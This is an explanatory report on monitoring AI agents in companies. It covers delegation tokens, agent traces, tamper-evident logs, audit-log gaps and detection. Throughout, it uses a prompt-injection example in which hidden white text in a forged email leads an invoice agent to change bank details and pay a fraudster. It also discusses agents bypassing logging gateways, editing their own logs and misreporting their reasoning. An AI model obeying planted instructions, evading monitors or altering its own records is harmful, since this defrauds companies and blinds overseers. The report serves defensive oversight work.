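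Security researchers have used the method on phishing, in which criminals set up fake websites to steal passwords. In *Fishing for Phishes* (2007), Rhiannon Weaver and Michael Collins compared two lists of phishing sites over 80 days. They estimated that the lists together captured about 40% of phishing scams but about 80% of the blocks of internet addresses used for them. Estimated coverage therefore depends heavily on what is counted. Weaver and Collins also had to account for each list being more likely to include certain kinds of phishing, just as each search for agents is more likely to find certain kinds of agent.

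The result is best treated as a minimum when both searches are good at finding the same obvious agents, as they often will be. Telling a board that there are at least 30 more agents is still more useful than reporting a count of 150 with no indication of what it leaves out.

### Do bans or amnesties bring out more agents?

There is very little evidence comparing bans with amnesties. The O'Reilly survey linked comprehensive AI policies with less unapproved use, but it did not compare these two approaches. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies not to shut down the environments where shadow agents appear, because those environments also produce useful work. The advice is reasonable, but the alliance does not test it.

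A strict ban may hide some agents. With Microsoft's Intune, a company can deny a computer access to protected company resources if a banned app is installed, even when the app is not running. Employees regain access by uninstalling the app, so the rule probably removes some agents. But a preview version of the feature cannot yet block editor extensions or standalone programs, and an employee who relies on an agent might switch to one of those or move the work to a home computer. The company would then count fewer banned apps, but some of the agents would be harder to find.

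An amnesty lets staff register agents by a set date without punishment, which removes one reason to hide them. It may achieve little if registered agents can't run during a month-long review, because staff would then lose the use of them by registering. It also wouldn't help find agents that nobody remembers.

A company could test whether an amnesty reveals agents that technical searches miss. It could offer the amnesty in half of its departments, chosen at random, and run the same searches in all of them before and after. If staff in the amnesty departments registered 40 agents and the searches had already found 35 of them, the amnesty would have added only five. If the searches had found only ten of them, the amnesty would have added 30, and the low overlap would also suggest that many more agents remained to be found.

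## How can an action be traced to the agent and the person behind it?

A CISO investigating a bad payment needs to know which agent made it and for whom, which an inventory of agents doesn't show. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), based on its survey for Strata, reports that only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments. Another 46% could do so in some. Since 45% had end-to-end session tracing, at least 17% had it and still could not always identify who was behind an action, which can happen when an agent logs in as somebody else.

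### Three ways for an agent to log in

The table shows what the payment system might record when the invoice agent pays the paper supplier, depending on how the agent logs in.

| Arrangement | Payment system's record | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents share a key | 09:14:12, £4,180 to the paper supplier, key "accounts-automation" | One of the three agents paid, or somebody who had copied the key |
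| The agent uses the clerk's login | 09:14:12, £4,180 to the paper supplier, user "clerk" | The clerk paid, or some software using the clerk's login |
| The agent has its own identity and acts by delegation | 09:14:12, £4,180 to the paper supplier, user "clerk", actor "invoice agent" | The invoice agent paid on the clerk's behalf |

A shared key is often the quickest way to get an agent working. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The investigator may therefore have to consider suspects beyond the three agents.

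The Palo Alto Networks survey found that it is also common to let the agent use the clerk's login. An honest clerk can then be blamed for the agent's mistakes, and a dishonest one can claim that the agent did it, which nobody can disprove. Shared logins therefore lack what NIST calls non-repudiation, which means that people cannot plausibly deny what they did.

An agent can also have its own identity without acting by delegation. The record then shows that the invoice agent made a payment, but not on whose behalf. This may be enough if the agent does one job for one department, because the inventory lists its owner. If six clerks can instruct the agent, the company needs delegation to identify which clerk's instruction led to a payment.

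### Following a payment through two hand-overs

Many companies can build delegation on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an extension that lets a program trade one token for a new one that can identify both the person and the program acting for them.

Suppose the company splits the invoice agent's work in two. The invoice agent now only checks bills and passes the approved ones to a payment agent, the only agent that can reach the payment system.

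The clerk logs in first, and the login system issues a token that identifies the clerk. The token can include a "may_act" field, which lists the invoice agent as allowed to act for the clerk.

At the first hand-over, the invoice agent sends the login system two tokens, the clerk's and its own, and asks for a third to use with the payment agent. The login system checks both and issues a token that names the clerk as its subject and the invoice agent in a field called "act", short for actor. If the agent sent only the clerk's token, it could at most get a token that let it impersonate the clerk, and the payment record would be no better than if it had borrowed the clerk's login.

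At the second hand-over, the invoice agent sends the payment agent its request and the new token. The payment agent exchanges that token and its own for one that the payment system will accept. The login system names the payment agent in the "act" field of the token it issues and nests the invoice agent inside that entry.

| Field | Clerk's token | After the first hand-over | After the second hand-over |
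|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Actor ("act") | None | Invoice agent | Payment agent, with the invoice agent nested inside |
| Where it works ("aud") | Login system | Payment agent | Payment system |
| Permissions ("scope") | Read orders, pay suppliers | Pay suppliers | Pay suppliers |
| Lifetime (set by "exp") | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

The payment system checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it, and that it covers payments. It can then record that the payment agent paid £4,180 on the clerk's behalf, at the invoice agent's request. A third agent would add another layer to the "act" field.

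The lifetimes in the table are examples, but one sample token from Jones and colleagues lasts only a minute. Short lifetimes matter because the new token does not depend on the old one after an exchange. If the company suspends the clerk's account at 09:14:10, a payment token issued a second earlier will keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel it.

The permissions in the table are broad, since "pay suppliers" covers any supplier and any amount. For more detailed permissions, NIST points to a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which could limit a token to one payment of £4,180 to one account. NIST also recommends tying each token to a secret key that the agent holds, so a thief would need to steal both the token and the key.

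Delegation is harder when the person is absent. An invoice may arrive at 3 a.m., long after the clerk's one-hour token has expired. For such cases the login system can issue a refresh token, which lets the agent obtain new tokens without the clerk. But this gives thieves a long-lived credential to steal, which short token lifetimes were supposed to prevent. It also makes the record less informative, because the clerk's name on a payment might mean only that the clerk agreed to give the agent access months earlier.

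### What the standard leaves open

A company can set all this up and still have poor records. Jones and colleagues do not require login systems to issue tokens with both names. The payment system also has to copy the "act" field into its log. If it copies only the subject, it will record the clerk as the payer, just as it would with a borrowed login. A CISO can check this by having the agent make a small payment and reading the log entry.

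Under the standard, the payment system must also ignore every actor except the current one when deciding whether to allow a payment. If an unapproved agent had started the chain, its name might be in the token, but the payment system could not use it to refuse the payment. The login system is the better place to stop such a chain because it can refuse to issue the token.

Longer chains are less reliable. According to an April draft from the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, the token exchange standard does not define a way to preserve and validate the path across several exchanges. One login system might keep the whole chain while another drops the earlier links. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules to fix this. Some disclose the full chain. Others disclose only part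 of it, which might suit a company that does not want its suppliers to see its internal agents.

McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token or to classify the actor. A token could therefore name the invoice agent without showing that it is an AI agent rather than ordinary software.

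These are all drafts, and there are competing proposals. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. A third effort at the IETF takes a different approach. A company that needs to trace payments through one or two agents on its own systems can use token exchange now. Building a long chain across several firms on any one of the drafts would be risky, because a competing proposal might become the standard instead.

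### What NIST is doing about agent identity

The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, wants to show companies how to combine the existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from February, proposed the project.

Four of the areas they want to explore match the steps of tracing a payment. Identification distinguishes agents from people, authorisation determines what each agent may do, delegation links the agent to a particular user, and logging connects each action to the agent that took it. The fifth area is tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that a company can consider this before it lets the agent act.

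The paper names six standards that the project might use.

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data | Reaching the accounting system |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens that grant limited access | Paying on the clerk's behalf |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms who is logging in | Confirming the clerk's identity |
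| SPIFFE and its software, SPIRE | Gives running programs identities that they can prove cryptographically | Giving the agent its own identity |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Removing the agent everywhere when it retires |
| Next Generation Access Control | Applies detailed access rules based on the attributes of users and resources | Limiting the agent to supplier invoices |

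Of these, only MCP was designed solely for AI agents, and it relies on OAuth for authorisation. NIST is assuming that companies can adapt their existing identity systems instead of starting again. This seems reasonable for agents that a company runs itself. The project leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it would not initially help with a supplier's agent that submits invoices through the company's web portal.

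Progress has been slow compared with the adoption of agents. The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses but still describes the demonstration project as "planned". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the centre has published a summary of the comments and opened an online hub where it will release material as the work progresses. The centre has yet to publish a draft project description. The end product would be a practice guide, with example systems that the centre builds from commercial products.

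In the meantime, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Controls for securing agents more generally are a separate effort. Booth and colleagues mention that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has requested information on the subject to help it develop guidelines.

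### Why matching records by time fails

Even a token with both names cannot distinguish two tasks that the same agent is doing for the same person. Suppose the clerk has asked the invoice agent to pay suppliers and, separately, to send the auditors a summary of last month's spending. Within five seconds, the company's systems record that the agent, acting for the clerk,

- reads purchase order 7731
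- reads the suppliers' bank details
- pays £4,180 to the paper supplier
- emails a file to an outside address.

The agent may have read the bank details to make the payment, which is routine, or to put them in the email, which could be a serious leak. An investigator who groups records by time will put all four records in one task. Grouping them by system would separate the payment from the order that justified it. If each record could belong to either of two tasks, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them. With ten records and three tasks, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. The investigator can rule out most of these by common sense, but may still be left with some that lead to different conclusions.

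*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that if the records contain nothing that links an action to its task, no method of analysis can recover the link from those records alone. The actions could be assigned to different tasks and the records would be exactly the same.

One proposed solution is a gateway, a program between the agents and their tools. When a person delegates a task, the gateway creates an identifier for that delegation and attaches it to the record of every tool call the agent makes for the task. If the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the gateway links the new delegation to the original one. The gateway also translates each tool's commands into a common vocabulary, such as "read", "write" and "share". When a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unbound, so that investigators can tell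 a missing link to a delegation from a missing record. The gateway does not need to read prompts or documents.

Mishra and Sharad tested how well investigators could reconstruct each delegation from ordinary records, without the gateway. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents doing three kinds of work, with 3,000 runs of each kind. One method used traces, which are log records linked across the steps of a task, but 20% to 40% of the simulated events had no trace identifier. Another grouped records that fell within a time window of between five seconds and two minutes.

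| Kind of work | Share of a delegation's records found with traces (median) | Share found with time windows (median) | Possible groupings with time windows (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel searches in several tools | 6% | 100% | 169 |
| Several agents sharing a task | 100% | 100% | 10,856 |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 4% | 100% | 130 |

Traces did badly on parallel searches and repeated attempts because the agent's actions did not form one continuous chain. A typical delegation with repeated attempts broke into 55 pieces. Traces did well when agents shared a task, but Mishra and Sharad attribute this to how they set up the simulation.

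The 100% scores for time windows are less impressive than they look. They measure how many of the right records a method finds, but not how many wrong ones it includes. A window that covered the whole day would also score 100%, and would be useless. The large numbers of possible groupings show the problem better. Time windows also missed some records in the harder cases. For one in twenty delegations with repeated attempts, they found 68% or less. (The paper's text credits some of these results to other methods than its results table does; the figures here follow the table.)

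Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that the gateway scored perfectly by design, because it records the answer that the other methods have to infer. The score also covers only calls that pass through the gateway, which the simulation set at about 80% of all calls. The researchers chose conditions that would stress the other methods, so the results do not show how often investigators fail at real companies. Both work for Splunk, which sells software for searching logs.

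The gateway seems to add little storage or delay. In a small test with real tool calls, it added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. For an invoice agent that writes 80,000 log entries a month, the extra storage would be about 20 megabytes. Getting every agent to use the gateway would be much harder. An agent built into a vendor's accounting package would bypass it, as would one that a clerk had connected without telling anyone. If the gateway has no records from a tool that an agent is supposed to use, the agent may be bypassing the gateway.

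### When the record is accurate but the action was not intended

Good identity records only partly solve the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. Norman Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output over the billing file in that folder, and it did.

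Delegation can prevent this version of the problem. If a junior employee who isn't allowed to approve payments asks the invoice agent to make one, the token has the employee as its subject. The payment system can then check both the employee's and the agent's permissions and reject the payment.

Delegation does not prevent the fraud in which a forged email gives new bank details for the paper supplier. The clerk authorised the agent to pay invoices and the agent made the payment, so the token is valid and every name in it is correct. If the agent may pay into new accounts, the payment system will accurately record the payment to the fraudster as made by the invoice agent on the clerk's behalf, and it will look like any other payment.

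The same thing happens in the procurement example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, where logs that look legitimate delay detection of the attacker. The agencies recommend that companies give each agent its own cryptographic identity and let agents delegate only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what. These measures would afterwards help investigators and might limit how long the attacker had, but each false approval would still appear under the trusted agent's name.

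Mishra and Sharad accept the same limit for their gateway. When a hidden instruction causes an action, the gateway attributes the action to the delegation under which the agent was working, and does not try to determine whether anyone intended it. Once someone has found the fraud, an investigator could still start from the false payment and list everything else the agent did under that delegation, including any change to the supplier's bank details.

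A person's approval of an action may not show that they intended it if they have too many requests to review. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Strata, 62% of respondents required human approval for financial transactions. A clerk who had to approve 2,000 payments a month would face about 95 every working day, and NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. The record of the clerk's click would not prove that the clerk had noticed a new account number on a payment.

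Booth and colleagues asked respondents to their concept paper how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how a company could keep a tamper-proof log of that intent. An agent's stated intent would not show that a payment was legitimate, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may sincerely report that it was paying a supplier. Tracking where data came from, the fifth area in their paper, is more promising for this kind of fraud because it could show that the new account number came from an outside email and not from the clerk or the supplier records.

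## What should be recorded, and what do the records miss?

To show that a new account number came from an outside email, an investigator needs a copy of the text the invoice agent read before it paid. The payment system never receives that text, and the agent's program saves it only if someone has turned on that kind of recording.

### A trace of one payment

Developers often record an agent's work as a trace, a set of spans that each describe one timed step. Every span carries its own identifier, the trace's identifier and that of its parent, the step that started it. Software can use these identifiers to put the steps back in order even when hundreds of invoices arrive at once.

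OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has defined names for the spans and fields that describe AI agents. Each run of an agent, each model call and each tool call becomes a span, as Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*. The trace for the paper supplier's genuine £4,180 invoice might look like this. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

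| Span | Parent | Start | Duration | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 09:14:05 | 10.3 s | invoke_agent invoice-agent | Completed |
| 2 | 1 | 09:14:08 | 1.2 s | chat, with the model's name | 2,900 tokens in, 40 out |
| 3 | 1 | 09:14:09 | 0.4 s | execute_tool look_up_order | No error |
| 4 | 1 | 09:14:10 | 1.8 s | chat, with the model's name | 3,200 tokens in, 60 out |
| 5 | 1 | 09:14:12 | 0.6 s | execute_tool pay_supplier | No error |
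| 6 | 1 | 09:14:13 | 1.9 s | chat, with the model's name | 3,500 tokens in, 80 out |
| 7 | 1 | 09:14:15 | 0.3 s | execute_tool send_email | No error |

Each span has further fields. The next table lists the main ones for span 1, which covers the whole run. The names and rules come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Field | Example | When to record it |
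|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | invoke_agent | Always |
| gen_ai.provider.name | The model provider | Always |
| gen_ai.agent.name | invoice-agent | When available |
| gen_ai.agent.version | 2.3 | When available |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | invoice-0412 | When available |
| gen_ai.request.model | The model the agent asked for | When available |
| gen_ai.response.model | The model that answered | Recommended |
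| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | 9,600 | Recommended |
| gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | 180 | Recommended |
| gen_ai.input.messages | The clerk's instruction, the email and the purchase order | Only if someone opts in |
| gen_ai.output.messages | The model's replies, including its request to pay £4,180 | Only if someone opts in |

The last two fields matter most to a fraud investigator, but they are off by default. Without them, an investigator can see that the agent called the payment tool but may not see the amount or the account the model asked for. The forged invoice would probably add one span, which would show the investigator that the agent changed the bank details but not that a line of white text had prompted the change.

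A trace also covers only the software that writes it. If the invoice agent sends the trace's identifier with its payment request and the payment system records it, an investigator can match the two records exactly. Otherwise, the investigator has to match them by comparing times. Records can be separate even when one company builds all the agents. In the IBM system that Siddharth and colleagues describe, each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request across several agents has to join their logs first.

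The field names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing recording tools to keep using the older version by default. Two agents in the same company may therefore use different names for the same thing, and a search for one name will miss the other agent's records.

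### What gets lost between the steps

A trace can be complete and show no errors even when the agent has done the wrong thing. In an invented example from *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), an expenses agent reads a receipt for a sightseeing tour, classifies it as a conference activity and reimburses it. In another, an agent cancels a patient's appointment before finding a new one, although the patient asked it to wait. Both traces show every step as successful. Somebody would have to read the text, or know the rule about the order of steps, to see the mistake.

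Other faults happen at steps that ordinary traces have no fields to record. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, look at the points where an agent's program moves information, for example from an email into the model's input or from the input into memory. Suppose the invoice agent reads the forged email on Tuesday and saves a note that the paper supplier has changed banks. A week later it reads the note and pays the new account. If the note doesn't include its source, the trace of the payment shows the agent relying on its own memory, with no link back to the email.

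During long tasks, many agents condense earlier text when it grows too long for the model. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the programs that did this kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. The clerk's instruction to pay only accounts on file could disappear halfway through a batch of invoices. To catch such a loss, the agent's program would have to record the list of constraints before and after each time it condenses the text.

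Shah and Kathrotia built software that makes such records and tested it on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. They compared it with OpenTelemetry-style spans and with a log of tool calls alone.

| Record | Faulty runs caught (of 120) | Clean runs wrongly flagged (of 120) | Faults traced to the right step (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 28 | 42 | 13 |
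| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Full records | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the researchers chose six kinds of fault that their records were designed to capture, such as a dropped constraint or an approval that the agent used twice. Real failures would include many that show up in an ordinary trace, and some that none of the three methods would catch.

Their comparison of individual fields is more useful to a company deciding what to add first. Removing the fields that link each piece of text to its source cut the share of faults traced to the right step from 98% to 48%, the largest drop of any they tried. Removing the before-and-after comparison of shortened text cut it only to 83%. For the invoice agent, a source label on every email, note and record would be the best first addition.

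### Six places to record

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed, and the same limit applies to what a log can record. The table compares six positions for the invoice agent.

| Where recording happens | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Every step the program handles, including memory and the text of model calls | What outside tools do with the data; anything the developers left out |
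| A gateway before the model | The instruction, the email text and the model's reply | Whether the agent carried out the reply; calls to a model through another route |
| A gateway before the tools | Each tool call, with its details and result | The reason for the call; actions that bypass the gateway |
| The operating system | Files opened, programs started and connections made | The meaning of those events; everything on other companies' computers |
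| The application acted on | The payment itself, with amount, account, time and credential | The email, the model's reply and often the agent's identity |
| The model provider | The text of requests under the company's key, while the provider keeps it | What the agent did next |

Records made in the agent's own software are the most complete, and of the options here, only they can trace a note from an email into the agent's memory and back out. They are also the easiest for a faulty or manipulated agent to interfere with. The payment system's record contains little detail but is hard to dispute, because it shows what happened to the money.

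A company can rarely choose among all six. It can use the first five for an agent it built and runs itself. For an agent inside a vendor's accounting package, it may have only the log the vendor provides and the bank statement. Model providers hold some of the most revealing records, but outsiders usually cannot get them. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) list model telemetry and internal logs among the evidence they cannot get.

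### AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that records from inside the agent's software. It wraps each of the agent's functions in code that writes one record when the function starts and another when it finishes or fails. Developers don't have to rewrite the agent to use the package.

AgentTrace sorts its records into three kinds. Operational records cover the functions the agent ran, with their timing and results. Cognitive records hold prompts, replies and any reasoning the model wrote out. Contextual records cover the agent's interactions with databases, files and outside services. All three share a trace identifier, so an investigator of the invoice agent could follow the payment request back to the model's reply, and then to the email. AgentTrace would therefore supply most of what the four separate records of the £4,180 payment lacked.

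AgentTrace is a reasonable design, but the paper does not evaluate how well it works. AlSayyad and colleagues call the overhead minimal but report no measurement of it, and they did not test whether the records help anyone find a fault or an attack.

If AgentTrace fails to write or send a record, the agent keeps running. This suits a developer who doesn't want a logging fault to stop a product. For payments, a company may instead want the payment system to refuse any request whose record has not arrived. Suppliers would then go unpaid whenever the logging system is down, so the rule makes most sense for large payments and changes of bank details.

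### Why agents should not write to their own logs

An agent that can edit its logs can erase evidence without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs because they are large.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend that ordinary code around the model write each record and send it to a store the agent cannot modify. The model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so it should not write the records itself. The code should also attach the source label, because in one study they cite, a single planted line of text defeated a simple check that relied on the source stated in the text.

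Each record can also include a hash of the one before it, so that tampering shows. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from data, and it changes if the data changes. Suppose record 3 shows the £4,180 payment. If someone changes the amount, record 3 no longer matches the hash stored in record 4. If they then update that hash, record 4 no longer matches the hash stored in record 5.

An administrator with full control of the store could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly send the latest hash elsewhere, such as to its auditors. An intruder would then have to alter both copies. Chaining also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker might still steer an agent towards an action that their records do not cover, or flood the log with irrelevant events.

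A second, independent record can reveal events missing from the first. Suppose the bank statement shows 2,000 payments on the invoice agent's credential in November, but the agent's traces account for only 1,988. The other 12 may be missing from the traces because logging failed, an agent bypassed it, or a thief used the credential. By comparing the two records, the company can identify which 12 payments to investigate, which it could not do from either record alone.

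The benefit of keeping two records depends on their failing separately. If each misses 2% of 2,000 payments at random, each will miss about 40, but on average fewer than one payment will be missing from both (0.02 × 0.02 × 2,000 = 0.8). If both records pass through the same server and it goes down for an hour, both will miss the payments made in that hour. A record that the payment system creates from the agent's reports is not independent either.

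### How much there is to store

If a large company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day and each task leaves 500 kilobytes of text, the records grow by 50 gigabytes a day, or about 18 terabytes a year. At 500 kilobytes per invoice, the invoice agent's 2,000 invoices a month would produce only one gigabyte, so a company with a few agents has little reason to limit what it records.

Much of the recorded text is repeated. A model typically receives the whole history of the task with every call, so an email the agent reads once is recorded again with each later call. If an agent makes 20 model calls and each adds 2.4 kilobytes of new text, the calls contain 2.4 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 504 kilobytes, of which only 48 are new. The company can store each piece of text once and have later records point to it.

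It can also keep short records with hashes instead of the text. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per record. If the same task made 20 model calls and 20 tool calls, keeping a record of about 500 bytes for each call would take about 20 kilobytes.

| What the company keeps | Per task | Per day | Per year | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of every call | 500 KB | 50 GB | 18 TB | Nothing the agent's program handled |
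| Each text once, plus short records pointing to it | 68 KB | 6.8 GB | 2.5 TB | Nothing, if the pointers still work |
| Short records only | 20 KB | 2 GB | 0.7 TB | The wording of emails, instructions and replies |
| Full text for one task in ten | 50 KB | 5 GB | 1.8 TB | Everything about nine tasks in ten |

Short records are more useful if the original text survives somewhere else. If the email server still has the forged message, the investigator can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the agent's record. The investigator must first convert the message to text the same way the agent did. A match then shows that the agent read exactly that message, including the white text. But no other system kept the model's reply, and no one can recover it from a hash.

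Companies commonly keep records of one task in ten to find slow or faulty software, where the same problem recurs thousands of times. This works poorly for fraud. If a fraudster receives five payments, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the company kept no record of the tasks that made them. Deciding at the start of each task whether to keep its record doesn't help much, because a forged invoice looks like any other at that point. The company would do better to keep the full text of every task that changes bank details or pays a new account.

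Records of agents that work by looking at a screen take up far more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that screenshots of a thousand steps take hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for short records. The screenshots are also hard to replace, because nobody can later capture a web page as it was.

### Full records and employees' privacy

The argument for keeping full text is strongest when harm is discovered late. The paper supplier took about six weeks to ask about its missing money. By then, an investigator without the text could find out which payments went wrong but not how the fraud worked, and so could not tell whether other suppliers' emails had been used in the same way.

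Recording the full text of model calls also creates risks. OpenTelemetry warns that this text is likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. The invoice agent's records would hold suppliers' bank details, and a general office assistant's might hold a manager's notes on someone's sick leave. A company that stores all this in one searchable place creates a target for theft and lets its administrators read what colleagues ask an AI system in confidence.

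Such records also show how people work. A manager could use the invoice agent's traces to calculate how long each clerk takes to approve a payment. Data protection law in the UK and the EU requires employers to have a lawful basis for monitoring staff, to tell them about it and to collect no more personal data than they need for that purpose. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs its agreement to use technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. If a security team switches on full recording to investigate fraud, the company may therefore not be allowed to use the same records to assess performance. Staff who feel watched may also move their work to agents the company doesn't know about.

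Suppliers mostly leave text out of the records by default. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send a company records of its tool calls, the folders people connect and whether a person approved each action. In current versions, the records omit prompts, replies and the details of tool calls unless an administrator turns them on, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. But they always include users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders, and error messages, which can repeat part of a request. Some older versions of the desktop program also send text if nobody has set the policy. A security team that wants no personal data in its logs has to filter the records itself.

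Replacing details with hashes protects them less than it appears to. British bank account numbers have eight digits, so a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities within minutes and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can test this way without the secret key.

A sensible compromise for the invoice agent is to keep short records for years and the full text for 90 days, which is more than enough to cover a supplier's six-week delay. The company could encrypt the text and let investigators open it only with a second person's approval and a written reason. For an assistant that staff use for all kinds of work, the privacy risk is greater and the fraud risk usually smaller, so a shorter period would be reasonable. The law also requires some companies to keep certain logs, which may set a minimum.

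### Written reasoning as evidence

A company that records full text will usually want to keep any reasoning the model writes out, because it can give an investigator a quick lead. If the invoice agent wrote "the supplier has new bank details, so I should update them first", the investigator can check for a message about bank details.

An agent's written reasoning does not prove why the agent acted, since it may omit the real cause. An email the agent read may have prompted the action even if the reasoning never mentions it. Models can also solve some hard problems without writing out any reasoning, and can partly control what their written reasoning shows.

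An experiment can provide stronger evidence. The investigator could run the agent on the recorded text 20 times in a test environment, then 20 more times with the white line removed, because a single pair of runs could differ by chance. If the agent changes the bank details in 18 of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, the line almost certainly caused the change, regardless of what the model wrote. This method requires the full original text and the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

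Companies that run a model on their own computers could record more. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it gave to each word. These values might show that the model was unsure about an account number, but they do not give a readable reason for what it did.

### Gaps in suppliers' audit logs

When companies buy agents, they depend on the supplier's audit log, the official record of who did what. Several such logs have had gaps.

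In July 2025, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could read a file without the access appearing in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that this could happen by accident, and that another researcher had told Microsoft about it a year earlier. Microsoft reportedly fixed the fault on 17 August 2025 without notifying customers (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1218*). Logs from before that date may therefore be incomplete, and a company that relies on them in a dispute may not know about the gaps.

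Copilot Studio, a separate Microsoft product for building agents, also failed to record some activity. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that in August 2025 it did not log four kinds of administrative change, including changes to an agent's login requirements and to the recording of its conversations. Someone could have turned off that recording without the change being logged. Copilot Studio logged all four when Knowles's employer, the monitoring company Datadog, retested it in October. In later tests, logging of two was unreliable again, and it remained so in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

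In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Claude Cowork activity was not captured in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, a service through which companies retrieve records of their staff's use of Claude. It advised companies that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* has since announced that the API covers Cowork for Enterprise customers. This coverage, still a test version, returns prompts, replies and tool calls with a verified user identity. When Cowork runs on an employee's own computer, the conversation history stays there. Enterprise administrators can retrieve it, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* states that they cannot centrally manage or delete it. Anthropic also cautions that the OpenTelemetry records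 do not replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

Reading a supplier's documentation would have revealed the gap in Cowork but neither of Microsoft's gaps. Knowles found the gap in Copilot Studio by making each change that Microsoft listed as logged, waiting 24 hours and searching for the record. Any company can do the same with its own agents by opening a test file, paying £1 to a test account, changing a setting and looking for all three actions in the log the next day. The test is worth repeating every month because logging for two events stopped working after Microsoft's repair.

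## How is harmful behaviour detected, and how well does detection work?

A company whose logs pass such a test will have a record of a fraudulent payment, but somebody still has to notice it among the invoice agent's 80,000 log entries a month. Security teams can use fixed rules, compare the agent's actions with its usual behaviour or stated plan, have a second AI model review the actions, or ask a person to approve them.

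### Five checks on the forged invoice

With fixed rules, the security team lists suspicious events in advance, such as a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed within the past week, and a program checks every event against the list. The bank-details rule flags the forged invoice however the fraudster worded the email, but it also flags payments to suppliers who really have changed banks. Fixed rules also miss frauds that nobody anticipated.

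A program can also learn from past logs what the invoice agent normally does. If the agent usually looks up one order, pays one familiar account and sends one email, a request for 5,000 suppliers' bank details will stand out, even though no rule covers it. But the program treats whatever it learned from as normal, so if the agent has overpaid every invoice by £2 since its first day, overpaying will look normal. A new version of the model may also suddenly change the agent's behaviour and set off alarms about harmless work.

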